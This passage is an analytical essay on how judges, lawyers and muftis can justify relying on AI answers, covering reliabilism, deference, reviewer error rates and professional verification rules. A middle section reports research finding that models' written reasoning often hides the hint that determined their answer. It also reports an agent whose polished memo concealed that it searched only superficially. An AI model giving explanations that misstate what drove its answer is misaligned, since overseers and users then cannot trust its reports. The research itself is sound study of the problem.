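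One of his reasons is that people can have good grounds for a conclusion and still believe it for bad ones. Arthur justifiably believes two facts that together imply a third. If he believes the third only because he hopes it is true, his belief is not justified, even though a good argument for it was available to him.

Goldman added a separate rule for inference because an inference can be only as good as its inputs. Under this rule, an inference justifies a new belief if the starting beliefs are justified and the method usually leads from true beliefs to true ones, a property he called *conditional reliability*. An inheritance calculator that is perfectly reliable in this sense will still give a wrong result if the user forgets to enter a surviving mother.

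Goldman wrote about processes in the believer's own head, but Sanford Goldberg extends the theory to testimony. If a witness's eyesight was too poor to justify what he reported, a listener who believes him isn't justified either, however carefully the listener judged his honesty. By the same reasoning, the process behind a judge's belief in an AI answer includes the model, its search, and the judge's reading of the result.

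The most discussed difficulty is the *generality problem*, which Conee and Feldman set out in detail in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Every belief comes from a single event, but that event belongs to many types of process, each with its own success rate. For example, when Smith looks out of the window and sees a maple tree, he is both using vision and recognising a tree in sunlight.

Suppose that fixed shares exceed the estate in 5 of 100 test questions on inheritance, and that a program gets those 5 wrong and the other 95 right. Its success rate is 95% overall but zero on questions like the one about the husband and two sisters. A mufti advising that family should use the zero rate to decide whether to trust the program's answer.

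James Beebe's solution supports this choice. He would use the broadest type that cannot be divided further in a way that changes the success rate. Separating cases by whether the shares exceed the estate changes the rate, so that division counts, but separating them by day of the week does not. Critics reply that repeated division may produce types so narrow that each contains only successes or only failures, and the success rate would then reflect only whether the belief is true. A scholar can stop earlier, at the narrowest type for which anyone has evidence.

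Reliabilists also have to explain why a source's own outputs cannot show that it is reliable. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads full, she notes the reading and, relying only on the gauge, notes that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is accurate, but her method could never have revealed an error in it. A lawyer makes the same mistake by accepting a chatbot's answers for a year without checking them and then citing a year of good answers as a reason to trust it.

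### Whether the believer must see the grounds

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, who has perfectly accurate clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day it leads Norman to believe that the president is in New York. Most people feel that Norman isn't justified in believing this, even though the process that produced the belief is reliable. *Internalism* is the view that justification must be accessible to the believer, and *externalism* is the view that it can depend on facts the believer cannot access.

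A scholar who uses an excellent AI tool without any reason to think it excellent is in Norman's position. Goldman later replied that people keep mental lists of reliable and unreliable methods and judge a belief by which methods its own method resembles. Clairvoyance resembles the unreliable ones, which may explain the reaction to Norman. But this account gives little guidance about a technology too new for people to have put on either list.

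Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts part of each view. He argues that LLMs can pass on information reliably, but that full knowledge requires understanding why a claim is true. When people lack that understanding, they should consistently assess the reliability of their sources. He applies these duties to each person's field of competence, so a Hanafi mufti ought to understand the grounds of a Hanafi ruling. On foreign tax law, the mufti may rely on a source he has assessed as reliable.

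That division is sensible, and it fits how scholars already use experts. Hila also predicts that reliable machines will make people less inclined to understand things for themselves, and so weaken professional knowledge. He argues for this but does not measure it. His description of LLMs as reliable transmitters is generous, given how often the legal research products tested in 2024 were wrong.

Knowing the grounds for a claim is different from knowing how a model produced it. A mufti who reads the verses on a husband's and sisters' shares and adds the fractions knows the grounds. An engineer could trace part of a model's arithmetic and still not know whether the sisters should bear the loss when the shares add up to more than the estate.

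### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to software. On his account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs most of the time over a suitable range of cases. Reliability therefore involves more than past performance. He contrasts this with justification by transparency, which requires showing how the algorithm's internal steps led to the output.

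Because people cannot observe a tendency directly, Durán looks for *reliability indicators* of three types. Applied to an inheritance tool, they might look like this:

| Type of indicator | What would count for an inheritance tool |
|---|---|
| Technical performance | Sound code and tests that include estates too small for the fixed shares |
| Use of the field's own knowledge | Separate rules for each school, and correct treatment of exclusions and residuary heirs |
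| Acceptance or rejection by the relevant community | Muftis and lawyers who try the tool, publish objections and repeat one another's tests |

Durán uses a notorious experiment to show why technical performance is not enough to justify believing a system's answer. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It was right about 95% of the time. Durán argues that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not represent.

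The conclusion is right, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's definition. If a reliable algorithm is one that gives mostly true outputs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time seems to qualify. The best defence is that the 95% was measured on one set of photographs. A method with no connection to what makes someone a criminal probably relies on a quirk of that set, and Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied one. On this reading, the second type of indicator is evidence about how well the measured accuracy will hold for new cases.

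A system may also be reliable in one country but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the best judgement of local doctors. Likewise, a Danish judge would need new evidence before relying on a legal tool that American lawyers find dependable.

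Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, examine objections to both approaches. Transparency often depends on a second program that explains the first. Users then need a reason to think the explanation is accurate, and using a third program to check it would raise the same question. Computational reliabilism avoids this regress, but users seldom have all the relevant indicators, so the few they have can count for too much. Durán and Pozzi call this problem the "tyranny of the few". A system can also make a disastrous mistake about one patient and still be reliable overall.

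*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) adds that whether a doctor or an AI system seems more reliable can depend on how broadly one describes the task. This is the generality problem again, and no list of indicators removes it. For a judge or mufti, computational reliabilism is most useful as a set of questions to ask a vendor, especially whether the tool represents the legal distinctions on which the case depends.

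### Whether the reasons must be the real ones

Another dispute is about the reasons in the answer. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has a disease and wants a convenient test. His motive explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

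Babic and colleagues argue that only normative reasons matter for justifying an AI system's decisions. An American appeals court reviewing a trial judge's decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound, without investigating what the judge was thinking. A judge who reads "navigable waters" in a statute as including wetlands may privately want to protect wetlands, but that wish doesn't make the interpretation better or worse. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter, but they conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain its outputs.

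Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, take the same position on decisions by public authorities. They hold that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour afterwards. They argue that if motives count at all, the relevant ones are the institution's, not those of the official who signs the decision.

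They are answering Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argued in 2023 that administrative law requires the reasons an official actually considered. Sarid and Ben-Zvi deny that people are black boxes in the relevant sense, because one can ask an official for reasons, treat the reply as revealing them, and examine the decision in light of those reasons.

Judicial practice gives Slosser and Olsen some support. US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of the majority writes the opinion, so the published reasons may include arguments that nobody had in mind at the vote. But judges sometimes change their vote because an opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot construct an acceptable argument for the outcome they favoured.

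American law does not fully adopt either position. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court said that an appeals court must uphold a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. But when a government agency makes a decision that the law leaves to its judgment, a court may uphold it only on the grounds the agency relied on, because the agency might have chosen differently on other grounds. In 2019, the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived.

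The distinction in *Chenery* helps in assessing AI answers. When the law has one correct answer, such as the Sunni shares for a husband and two full sisters, a complete and valid argument is enough, however the model reached the answer. But when several answers are defensible, as when a posek chooses between two respectable opinions, the model may be able to produce a persuasive argument for each. The quality of the argument then does not show why the output favoured one answer, and the cause might be something irrelevant, such as the questioner's evident preference.

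### Measuring whether stated reasons are faithful

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations are faithful. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it.

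The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working text in 25% of such cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the working text gave a different route to the answer. The unfaithful explanations were also longer on average than the faithful ones, so length is not a reliable sign of candour.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A model that consistently says yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, must be rationalising at least one of its answers. They found this pattern in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

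The experiments on Claude 3.7 Sonnet measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The paired questions detect a systematic bias only if it is strong enough to produce incompatible answers, while the hints deliberately introduce an outside influence. The figures show that fluent reasoning can omit what determined an answer. They don't measure how often this happens in current legal products, because neither experiment used legal questions and the developers have since replaced all these models.

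The human judges in the war-crimes appeal described earlier showed the same gap. The defendant's character swayed their decisions, but their written reasons left it out. Researchers could use the same materials to test models' legal reasoning. This test could even be more precise, because researchers can give one model both versions of a case, whereas a judge who has decided the first version can't approach the second afresh.

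Books can also, through innocent mistakes, print a correct answer with incorrect working. The IILS notes include an estate with a mother, a husband, a full sister and four maternal half-siblings. They print the sister's initial share as 1/9 and the half-siblings' as 3/4, when the correct shares are 1/2 and 1/3. The final shares are still correct, at 1/9 for the mother, 3/9 for the husband, 3/9 for the sister and 2/9 for the half-siblings together, so whoever worked them out cannot have used the printed steps. A student could learn the right division of this estate from the result but would get the next one wrong by copying the method.

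Unfaithful reasons do less harm to a reader who can test the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers to hard questions are right half the time, and that it gives a persuasive argument for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A reader who is merely persuaded should then be 60% confident:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If the reader knows the law well enough to see through two-thirds of the persuasive wrong arguments, without rejecting any right ones, the figure rises to about 82%:

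0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The model is no more faithful in the second calculation. All of the improvement comes from the reader.

Some tools, such as LIME, try to explain an output without examining the inner workings of the system that produced it. LIME fits a simple model around a single decision to show which factors seem to have mattered, such as a loan applicant's income. Babic and colleagues compare this model to a straight line touching a curve, which is accurate only near the point of contact. The explanation for one applicant may not hold for the next, so a court could not derive a general rule from it.

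### Designs that expose more of the process

Developers can avoid part of the problem by moving some of the work out of the language model. The oldest way to do this is the *expert system*, which dominated commercial AI in the 1980s and 1990s. As Hila describes it, people write facts and rules into a knowledge base, and an inference engine applies the rules one after another. The engine can work forward from the facts to a conclusion or backward from a proposed conclusion to the facts that would support it. Another component shows the user how the system reached its result.

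Inheritance suits this design well. A Sunni calculator could proceed as follows:

1. Deduct funeral costs, debts and valid bequests.
2. List the surviving relatives and remove those whom closer relatives exclude.
3. Look up the fixed share of each remaining heir.
4. If the shares exceed the estate, divide each by their total.
5. If they fall short, give the surplus to the residuary heirs. If there are none, return it to the eligible fixed-share heirs in proportion, a step called *radd*.

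The explanation is faithful because the software prints the rules it applied, and a jurist reading them could notice if one was missing. For example, KINS describes a special ruling by Umar for someone who leaves a spouse and both parents but no children, in which the mother takes a third of what remains after the spouse's share. If the spouse is a husband, she gets a third of a half, or 1/6. The five steps above would give her 1/3 unless step 3 included this exception.

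A language model can still help by turning a family's letter into a list of heirs for the calculator. If the list is right 90% of the time and the calculator never errs, the result will be right about 90% of the time. A mufti can then concentrate on checking the list. Similar calculators work for court deadlines and some taxes, but they work badly for standards such as reasonable care, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

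*Formal argument structures* suit questions in which rules and exceptions compete. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed an influential version in 1995. Software based on it stores arguments and records which ones attack which others. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects those that an accepted argument attacks, and repeats this with the rest.

Suppose a son has caused his father's death by accident:

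- Argument A is that a son inherits the remainder.
- Argument B attacks A, because a person who kills a relative does not inherit from him.
- Argument C attacks B, because Maliki law lets someone who killed by accident inherit from the estate, though not from the compensation for the death.

In Maliki law nothing attacks C, so the software accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. Hanafi law does not recognise C in this case, so the software accepts B and the son inherits nothing. A scholar can see where the schools differ and which fact the result depends on. The structure cannot show an argument that nobody entered, and if a language model extracted the arguments from books, someone has to check them against the books.

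*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design called Mecellem, after the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code. It would connect statutes, precedents and documents in a network and separate public legal rules from the facts and intentions in a particular case. Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı work for NewMind AI, the company behind the proposal, and promise results that users can audit and contest. A visible link between two documents makes it easier to ask why a system connected them, but the link may still be wrong.

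*Logged retrieval* records each search, the version of the collection, the passages found and the text the software gave the model. It is most useful for finding sources and tracing mistakes. If an answer about the two sisters omits the Twelver view, the log can show whether the collection lacked Shia books, the search missed them, or the model received a relevant passage but left the view out. Each fault needs a different repair. But the log cannot show whether a passage the model received influenced the answer.

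A writer for No5, an English barristers' chambers, doubts that such additions solve the problem. The writer argues that dividing a task among several AI agents only repeats the opacity at each stage, and that a later check cannot establish whether an earlier step was justified. On this view, the system needs to be entitled to take each step before it goes on to the next.

This warning is fair for designs in which one model approves another's reading of an ambiguous precedent, but too pessimistic about steps whose results can be checked directly. Anyone can confirm that shares of 3/7 and 4/7 add up to one and are in the same ratio as 1/2 and 2/3, regardless of what produced them. A developer can require the software to stop if the shares fail that check, but no comparable check can settle whether a court should extend a precedent to new facts.

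## How much weight to give an AI answer, and what human review adds

A scholar who has checked an AI answer as far as she can may still disagree with it. Suppose a judge thinks a contract claim is out of time, but a research tool that is usually right about limitation periods gives the opposite answer. She has to decide how far that answer should change her mind. Courts and professional bodies have mostly addressed the more practical question of how carefully she must review the output, and they have written their rules on the assumption that review catches mistakes.

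### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's decision *preempts* some of a person's own reasons, replacing them rather than being weighed alongside them. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. If each then reconsidered the arguments and complied only when he agreed with the decision, going to the arbitrator would have been pointless. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, people who recognise that someone else is more likely to reach the truth on a subject should adopt that person's belief instead of relying on their own reasoning.

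Preemptionists rely mainly on the source's track record. If a doctor's diagnoses are right 90% of the time and a patient's guesses 60% of the time, a patient who replaces the diagnosis with their own guess will usually end up with a worse answer.

Philosophers who hold a *total-evidence* view, such as Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, reply that an expert's verdict is evidence, perhaps very strong evidence, to weigh with the rest. Lackey worries about people who have learned to trust a corrupt authority. If they set aside their own reasons whenever the authority gives a view, they ignore the very reasons that would have shown them it was corrupt.

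Taqlid, a layperson's reliance on a qualified jurist's ruling, resembles preemption, but Islamic law treats jurists themselves differently. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) reports agreement that a jurist who has investigated a question and reached a view may not follow another jurist who disagrees. The dispute was over whether a jurist who had not yet investigated could follow another. The rule stops a jurist from ruling by a conclusion he thinks is wrong, but a colleague's disagreement can still lead him to re-examine the sources.

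### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to software. It argues that some AI systems may be *artificial epistemic authorities*, meaning that they are much better placed than the user to reach the truth in some domain and can help the user reach it. Lange defines this authority relative to the user, so a tool might be an authority for a new clerk but not for a specialist judge asking the same question.

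Lange thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. Users may assume from a system's good average record that it has already considered whatever they know. The system also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people recognise when an expert is beyond their competence. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output also loses her reasons without getting new ones from the system. This last objection, like Duede's, applies better to image classifiers than to legal research tools, whose arguments a lawyer can assess.

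He therefore prefers a total-evidence view, and proposes that users withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

1. *Domain mismatch.* The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
2. *Undermined reliability.* There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. *Conflicting authority.* A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. *Novel evidence.* The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

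A user should defer to an AI tool's answer unless they have a reason to doubt it. For example, a judge who asks the tool for a limitation period might find that nobody has tested it on her state's law, that it often mixes up two states' periods, or that a leading treatise contradicts its answer. She might also know from the case file that the parties had agreed on a shorter period.

Lange's default rule brings his account closer to preemption than its name suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, the judge's ordinary doubts have no effect on what she accepts. Preemptionists can also allow exceptions that concern the source's credibility, as Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann do. The clearest difference from preemption is the fourth condition, which allows a user's own evidence about the question to count. This condition is also the easiest to abuse, since almost anyone who dislikes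 an answer can think of something the system may have missed.

Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions arises. He thinks rigorously validated tools for reading medical images come close. A general chatbot answering questions of fiqh does not, so on his account a mufti has no default duty to defer to it, though its answer may still be evidence.

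### What a disagreement should do to a scholar's confidence

A scholar can calculate how much weight to give an answer if she can estimate two numbers. Take a question with two possible answers. Let c be her confidence in her own answer, and r the rate at which the system is right on questions of this kind. If the system disagrees with her, her new confidence should be

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

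The first term, c(1 − r), is the chance that she is right and the system is wrong. The other term, (1 − c)r, is the chance that the system is right and she is wrong. Suppose she is 70% confident of a ruling. If the system is right 90% of the time, the result is

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27) ≈ 21%

If it is right only 60% of the time, the result is

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18) ≈ 61%

She should switch to the better system's answer, but the weaker system's answer should only make her somewhat less sure of her own. In general, she should switch when r is greater than c.

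Preemptionists can use the same numbers to argue that deferring to the system only some of the time lowers accuracy. Over 100 such questions, the scholar alone would get 70 right and the system 90. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of these. A scholar who always follows the system gets 90 right, while one who follows it on a random half of the disagreements gets about 80.

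But a scholar is rarely equally sure of everything. Suppose she can identify 20 of the 100 questions on which she is right 95% of the time. If she keeps her own view on those and follows the system, which is right 90% of the time, on the rest, she gets 19 + 72 = 91 right, one more than if she always deferred. If she is overconfident and is right on only 80% of the 20, she gets 88, two fewer than if she always deferred. Her own judgement therefore adds little when the system is much better than she is, and it can easily do harm. It adds more when the gap is smaller. If the system were right only 75% of the time, keeping her own view on the 20 questions would raise the total from 75 to 79.

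The reviewer benefits from forming her own view even if she always accepts the system's answer. That answer is right about 95% of the time when the two agree and about 79% of the time when they disagree, so she can use the disagreements to identify which third of the answers to research further.

### Sources that share their mistakes

The calculation assumes that the scholar and the system make mistakes independently, but often they do not. Both may have learned the law from the same textbook, or the system may have retrieved the article she based her view on. In the table, which uses invented numbers, their accuracy stays at 70% and 90% but they share more of their mistakes.

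| Out of 100 questions | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the system right | 27 | 22 |
| Only the scholar right | 7 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Chance that she is right when they agree | 95% | 89% |
| Chance that she is right when they disagree | 21% | 8% |

If a human reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the AI system, their agreement is less reassuring. Disagreement is also stronger evidence that the reviewer is wrong, because the system seldom makes a mistake that she does not make too.

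Three chatbots trained on much the same web pages are worth less than three independent opinions. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman describes the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own word. Hadith critics applied a similar principle to the report that actions are judged by intentions. Many people transmitted it from Yahya ibn Sa'id, but critics still classed it as a solitary report because only one line of transmitters connects him to the Prophet.

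A scholar can also make an AI's answer less independent of her own view by revealing that view in her question, since models sometimes accept a question's false assumptions. Ho and Martin gave a language model questions from the oral argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. One question contained an incorrect reading of a precedent, and the model reasoned from it.

### How a novice can judge an expert

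Goldman's main concern in that paper was how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. Because the novice cannot settle the question directly, he lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead. Applied to AI, these help a layperson much less than they help a scholar working in her own field.

| Goldman's evidence | What a layperson can do | What a scholar can add in her own field |
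|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Notice which sounds better | Assess the argument itself |
| Agreement of other experts | Ask more chatbots | Judge which authors reached their views independently |
| Credentials | Read the vendor's claims | Read published tests and see what they measured |
| Interests and biases | Ask who profits | Notice a slant in the answers |
| Past record | Seldom tell which past answers were right | Test the system on questions she has already decided |

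Goldman had most hope for an expert's track record, because anyone can later check some claims that only an expert can make. A layperson cannot calculate the date of an eclipse but can see whether it happens. A client can check some legal predictions in the same way, such as whether the court will dismiss the case. A believer never gets such confirmation that a religious ruling was what God intended.

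Feeling that you understand something is poor evidence that you do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentLens*, gave 16 people without legal training an AI reading tool that explained Chinese court judgments and linked each explanation to the text. The readers worked faster than with an ordinary PDF and reported understanding the decisions better, but their scores on a comprehension test did not reliably differ, though with so few readers the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

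### Whether reviewers catch AI mistakes

Human review improves a tool's answers only if reviewers correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Williams accordingly describes appropriate reliance by two rates, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its wrong answers that reviewers correct, and f the share of its right answers that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only when

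e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of an AI tool's wrong answers but make 5% of its right answers wrong. Their review would lower a 10% error rate only to 8.5%, and would raise a 2% error rate to 5.7%. A scholar who changes an answer only after finding a source against it will make far fewer than 5% of right answers wrong, so her way of reviewing matters as much as her knowledge. Williams finds that no body of evidence establishes these rates for legal work.

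Forming a view before seeing an AI's assessment can protect people from its errors. In two experiments on simulated legal cases, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compared people who judged the testimony before seeing the AI's assessment with people who saw the assessment first. When the AI was wrong, those who had judged first were closer to what the testimony indicated. When the AI was right, seeing the assessment first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second, which had a larger and more varied sample.

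Legal training does not remove this kind of influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites evidence that judges are subject to confirmation bias and to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. In one experiment it cites, by Birte Englich and colleagues (2006), German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine proposed about eight months on average, compared with about five months for those who rolled three. A sentence suggested by an AI tool is much more plausible than a number from a dice roll, so it could also act as an anchor.

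The most direct way to test whether people remove an AI tool's mistakes is to check their finished work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which law students did six legal tasks with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations at about the same rate as work done without AI. Work done with o1-preview had deeper analysis but also new hallucinations, which remained despite whatever checking the students did. OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, so the trial provides little evidence about the errors of current models, but students' checking habits may have changed less.

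Review can also fail when a person with a good draft accepts changes that make it worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues of about 100 upper-level law students. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the students first wrote a memo drawing together unfamiliar legal materials, and only one group could use AI. Without AI, both groups then took a closed-book comprehension test and applied the law to new facts. Finally, both used AI to revise what they had written about those facts.

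In the revision stage, students with weak drafts often improved them, while some with strong drafts made theirs worse. Minnesota Law suggests that AI replaced careful thinking in these cases. Chance could explain part of the pattern, because an unusually good first mark tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually bad mark by a higher one. Every student revised with AI, so there was no comparison group revising without it to show how much of the pattern was due to chance. The finding is more credible because an earlier experiment, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), also found that GPT-4's effect on law exam answers depended heavily on students' initial skill.

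The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group received the assistant and training in its use, another received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. In districts with the median share of judges who had both the assistant and training in its use, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

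The researchers did not measure whether judges caught JudgeGPT's mistakes, and Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) notes that the study does not report hallucination rates. Appeals are only a rough measure of missed errors, because losing parties may not notice a misread precedent or may be unable to afford an appeal. The chat logs are more informative than appeals. Judges with specific training asked fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard to verify, and more often used the tool to improve or summarise text. The training may have steered judges away from risky uses more than it improved their ability to find errors.

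### Why people stop checking

Warnings do not reliably make people check. In LSJ's *The Sirens Song of GenAI*, a researcher describes students who did not follow instructions on responsible AI use, even after training and feedback. The researcher proposes that this happens through *verification drift*, in which people start out cautious, read a series of fluent and mostly accurate passages, and come to think that checking is unnecessary. This is a hypothesis, not a measured effect, but it is plausible for a fairly good tool, because if 95 of 100 checks find nothing wrong, each new check feels like wasted time.

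Experiencing errors firsthand may do more than warnings to make people check AI answers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The students reported on themselves at a single point in time, so the causation may run the other way, because students who check more will also find more fabrications.

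A reprimand may not stop a lawyer from citing false cases again. Scientific American reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in April 2026 for repeated false citations. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised it would not happen again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Judges' chambers have made similar mistakes. Ho and Martin describe orders by two federal judges that contained hallucinations after their staff used AI to help draft them, even though the orders had gone through people whose job is to know the case. One order attributed invented quotations to the defendants and misstated whether earlier motions had succeeded.

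Even an attentive reader can't detect some faults from the output alone. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to analyse public objections to the repeal of US environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, the agent found a docket with 88,800 comments and wrote a well-organised memo with citations. Ho and Martin had to examine its searches to discover that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each one.

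### Whether reliance erodes skill

Lange also considers *expertise atrophy*, the gradual loss of skill in experts who consistently defer to AI. He argues that his account reduces this danger because users must stay alert to the four conditions for withholding deference. But requiring users to stay alert does not give them practice in the skills they need to do so. A judge must know the law well to notice evidence that the system missed, and she may lose that knowledge if she defers whenever she notices nothing.

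The Minnesota study is somewhat reassuring about the short term. Students who used AI for the first memo wrote it 50% to 70% better and more quickly, and they also did better when they later applied the law without AI. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the result surprised the researchers. TaxProf Blog reports that early use of AI did not interfere with the comprehension test. The better first memos may have prepared the students better for the next stage.

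The students did a single sequence of tasks, so the results cannot show how years of drafting with AI affect lawyers. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the study compared people who used AI from the outset with people who used it only as a final editor, not with people who didn't use AI at all.

Some longer-term evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other changes may have contributed. Legal reading differs from watching a video for polyps, but both depend on noticing something nobody has pointed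 out.

### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing ethical duties to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and they must verify its output, though how much depends on the tool and the task. They may draw on other people's expertise to do so. The opinion does not specify how much verification any particular task needs.

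New York's court system adopted 22 NYCRR Part 161 in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. It permits AI in court filings and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under the model rule, users must understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, review AI-assisted filings carefully, and independently verify that they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing a filing certifies that this review took place, and a court may impose sanctions if it did not. People without lawyers have the same duties.

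Different rules apply inside the courts. New York's interim policy for judges and court staff classifies general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal research and writing, and requires AI training for the whole workforce. The court system's technology division approves particular tools, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a given task. The Volokh Conspiracy describes interim guidance for federal courts that recommends independently verifying all AI output and reminds judges and staff that they are accountable for work done with AI.

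### Training, checklists and review in place of evidence

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that nobody can verify in proportion to a tool's weaknesses without the missing evidence on how it fails. Where institutions cannot find that evidence, they prescribe a process:

- *Policies* require staff to verify the output but do not specify how much checking is enough.
- *Training* teaches lawyers that they should know a tool's limits, although nobody has measured those limits.
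- *Specialists* are supposed to advise on reliability but have no settled body of evidence to consult.
- *Pilots and local tests* produce small private results that soon go out of date.
- *Human review* catches invented citations more easily than misinterpretations or missing authorities.

Williams calls it a category error to treat completing a process as evidence that a tool is reliable. The state bar's AI committee came close to conceding this when it questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they do not understand, but it still told them to vet tools for reliability.

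In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge improvised a test of Microsoft Copilot, which an expert had used to check a financial calculation. The judge entered a similar calculation into Copilot on several court computers and got slightly different figures. The differences were a sensible reason for caution, but they did not establish how often Copilot gets such calculations wrong.

Williams uses *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, decided by a federal court in Mississippi in June 2026, to show that a verification policy can fail. A law firm's written policy required independent verification of an AI tool's output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. The court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. In Williams's view, the policy failed because it did not say how much verification the tool and task required.

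*Withers* supports a weaker conclusion than that. Williams himself describes citation checking as a defined task for which lawyers have adequate software. A lawyer does not need an error rate to know that every case in a brief must exist. The policy already required verification, and a table of error rates would probably not have helped a lawyer who did not verify properly. Williams's argument is stronger for tasks such as checking a memo's interpretation of a line of cases, where lawyers cannot redo everything and have to choose what to examine.

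Courts do have the right kind of evidence for one task, which is finding the relevant documents in the huge collections that large lawsuits can involve. American courts have accepted software for this for more than a decade. Lawyers mark a random sample by hand and compare it with the software's choices. If the sample contains 200 relevant documents and the software found 170 of them, it has found about 85%. Williams credits this success to cooperation between lawyers and computing researchers. He also explains that it is hard to repeat because the documents are a fixed set, marking a sample is affordable, and the law requires only a reasonable rate of success. A generated brief usually lacks these advantages, and a court will not excuse even one invented case in 20.

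### What accountability adds

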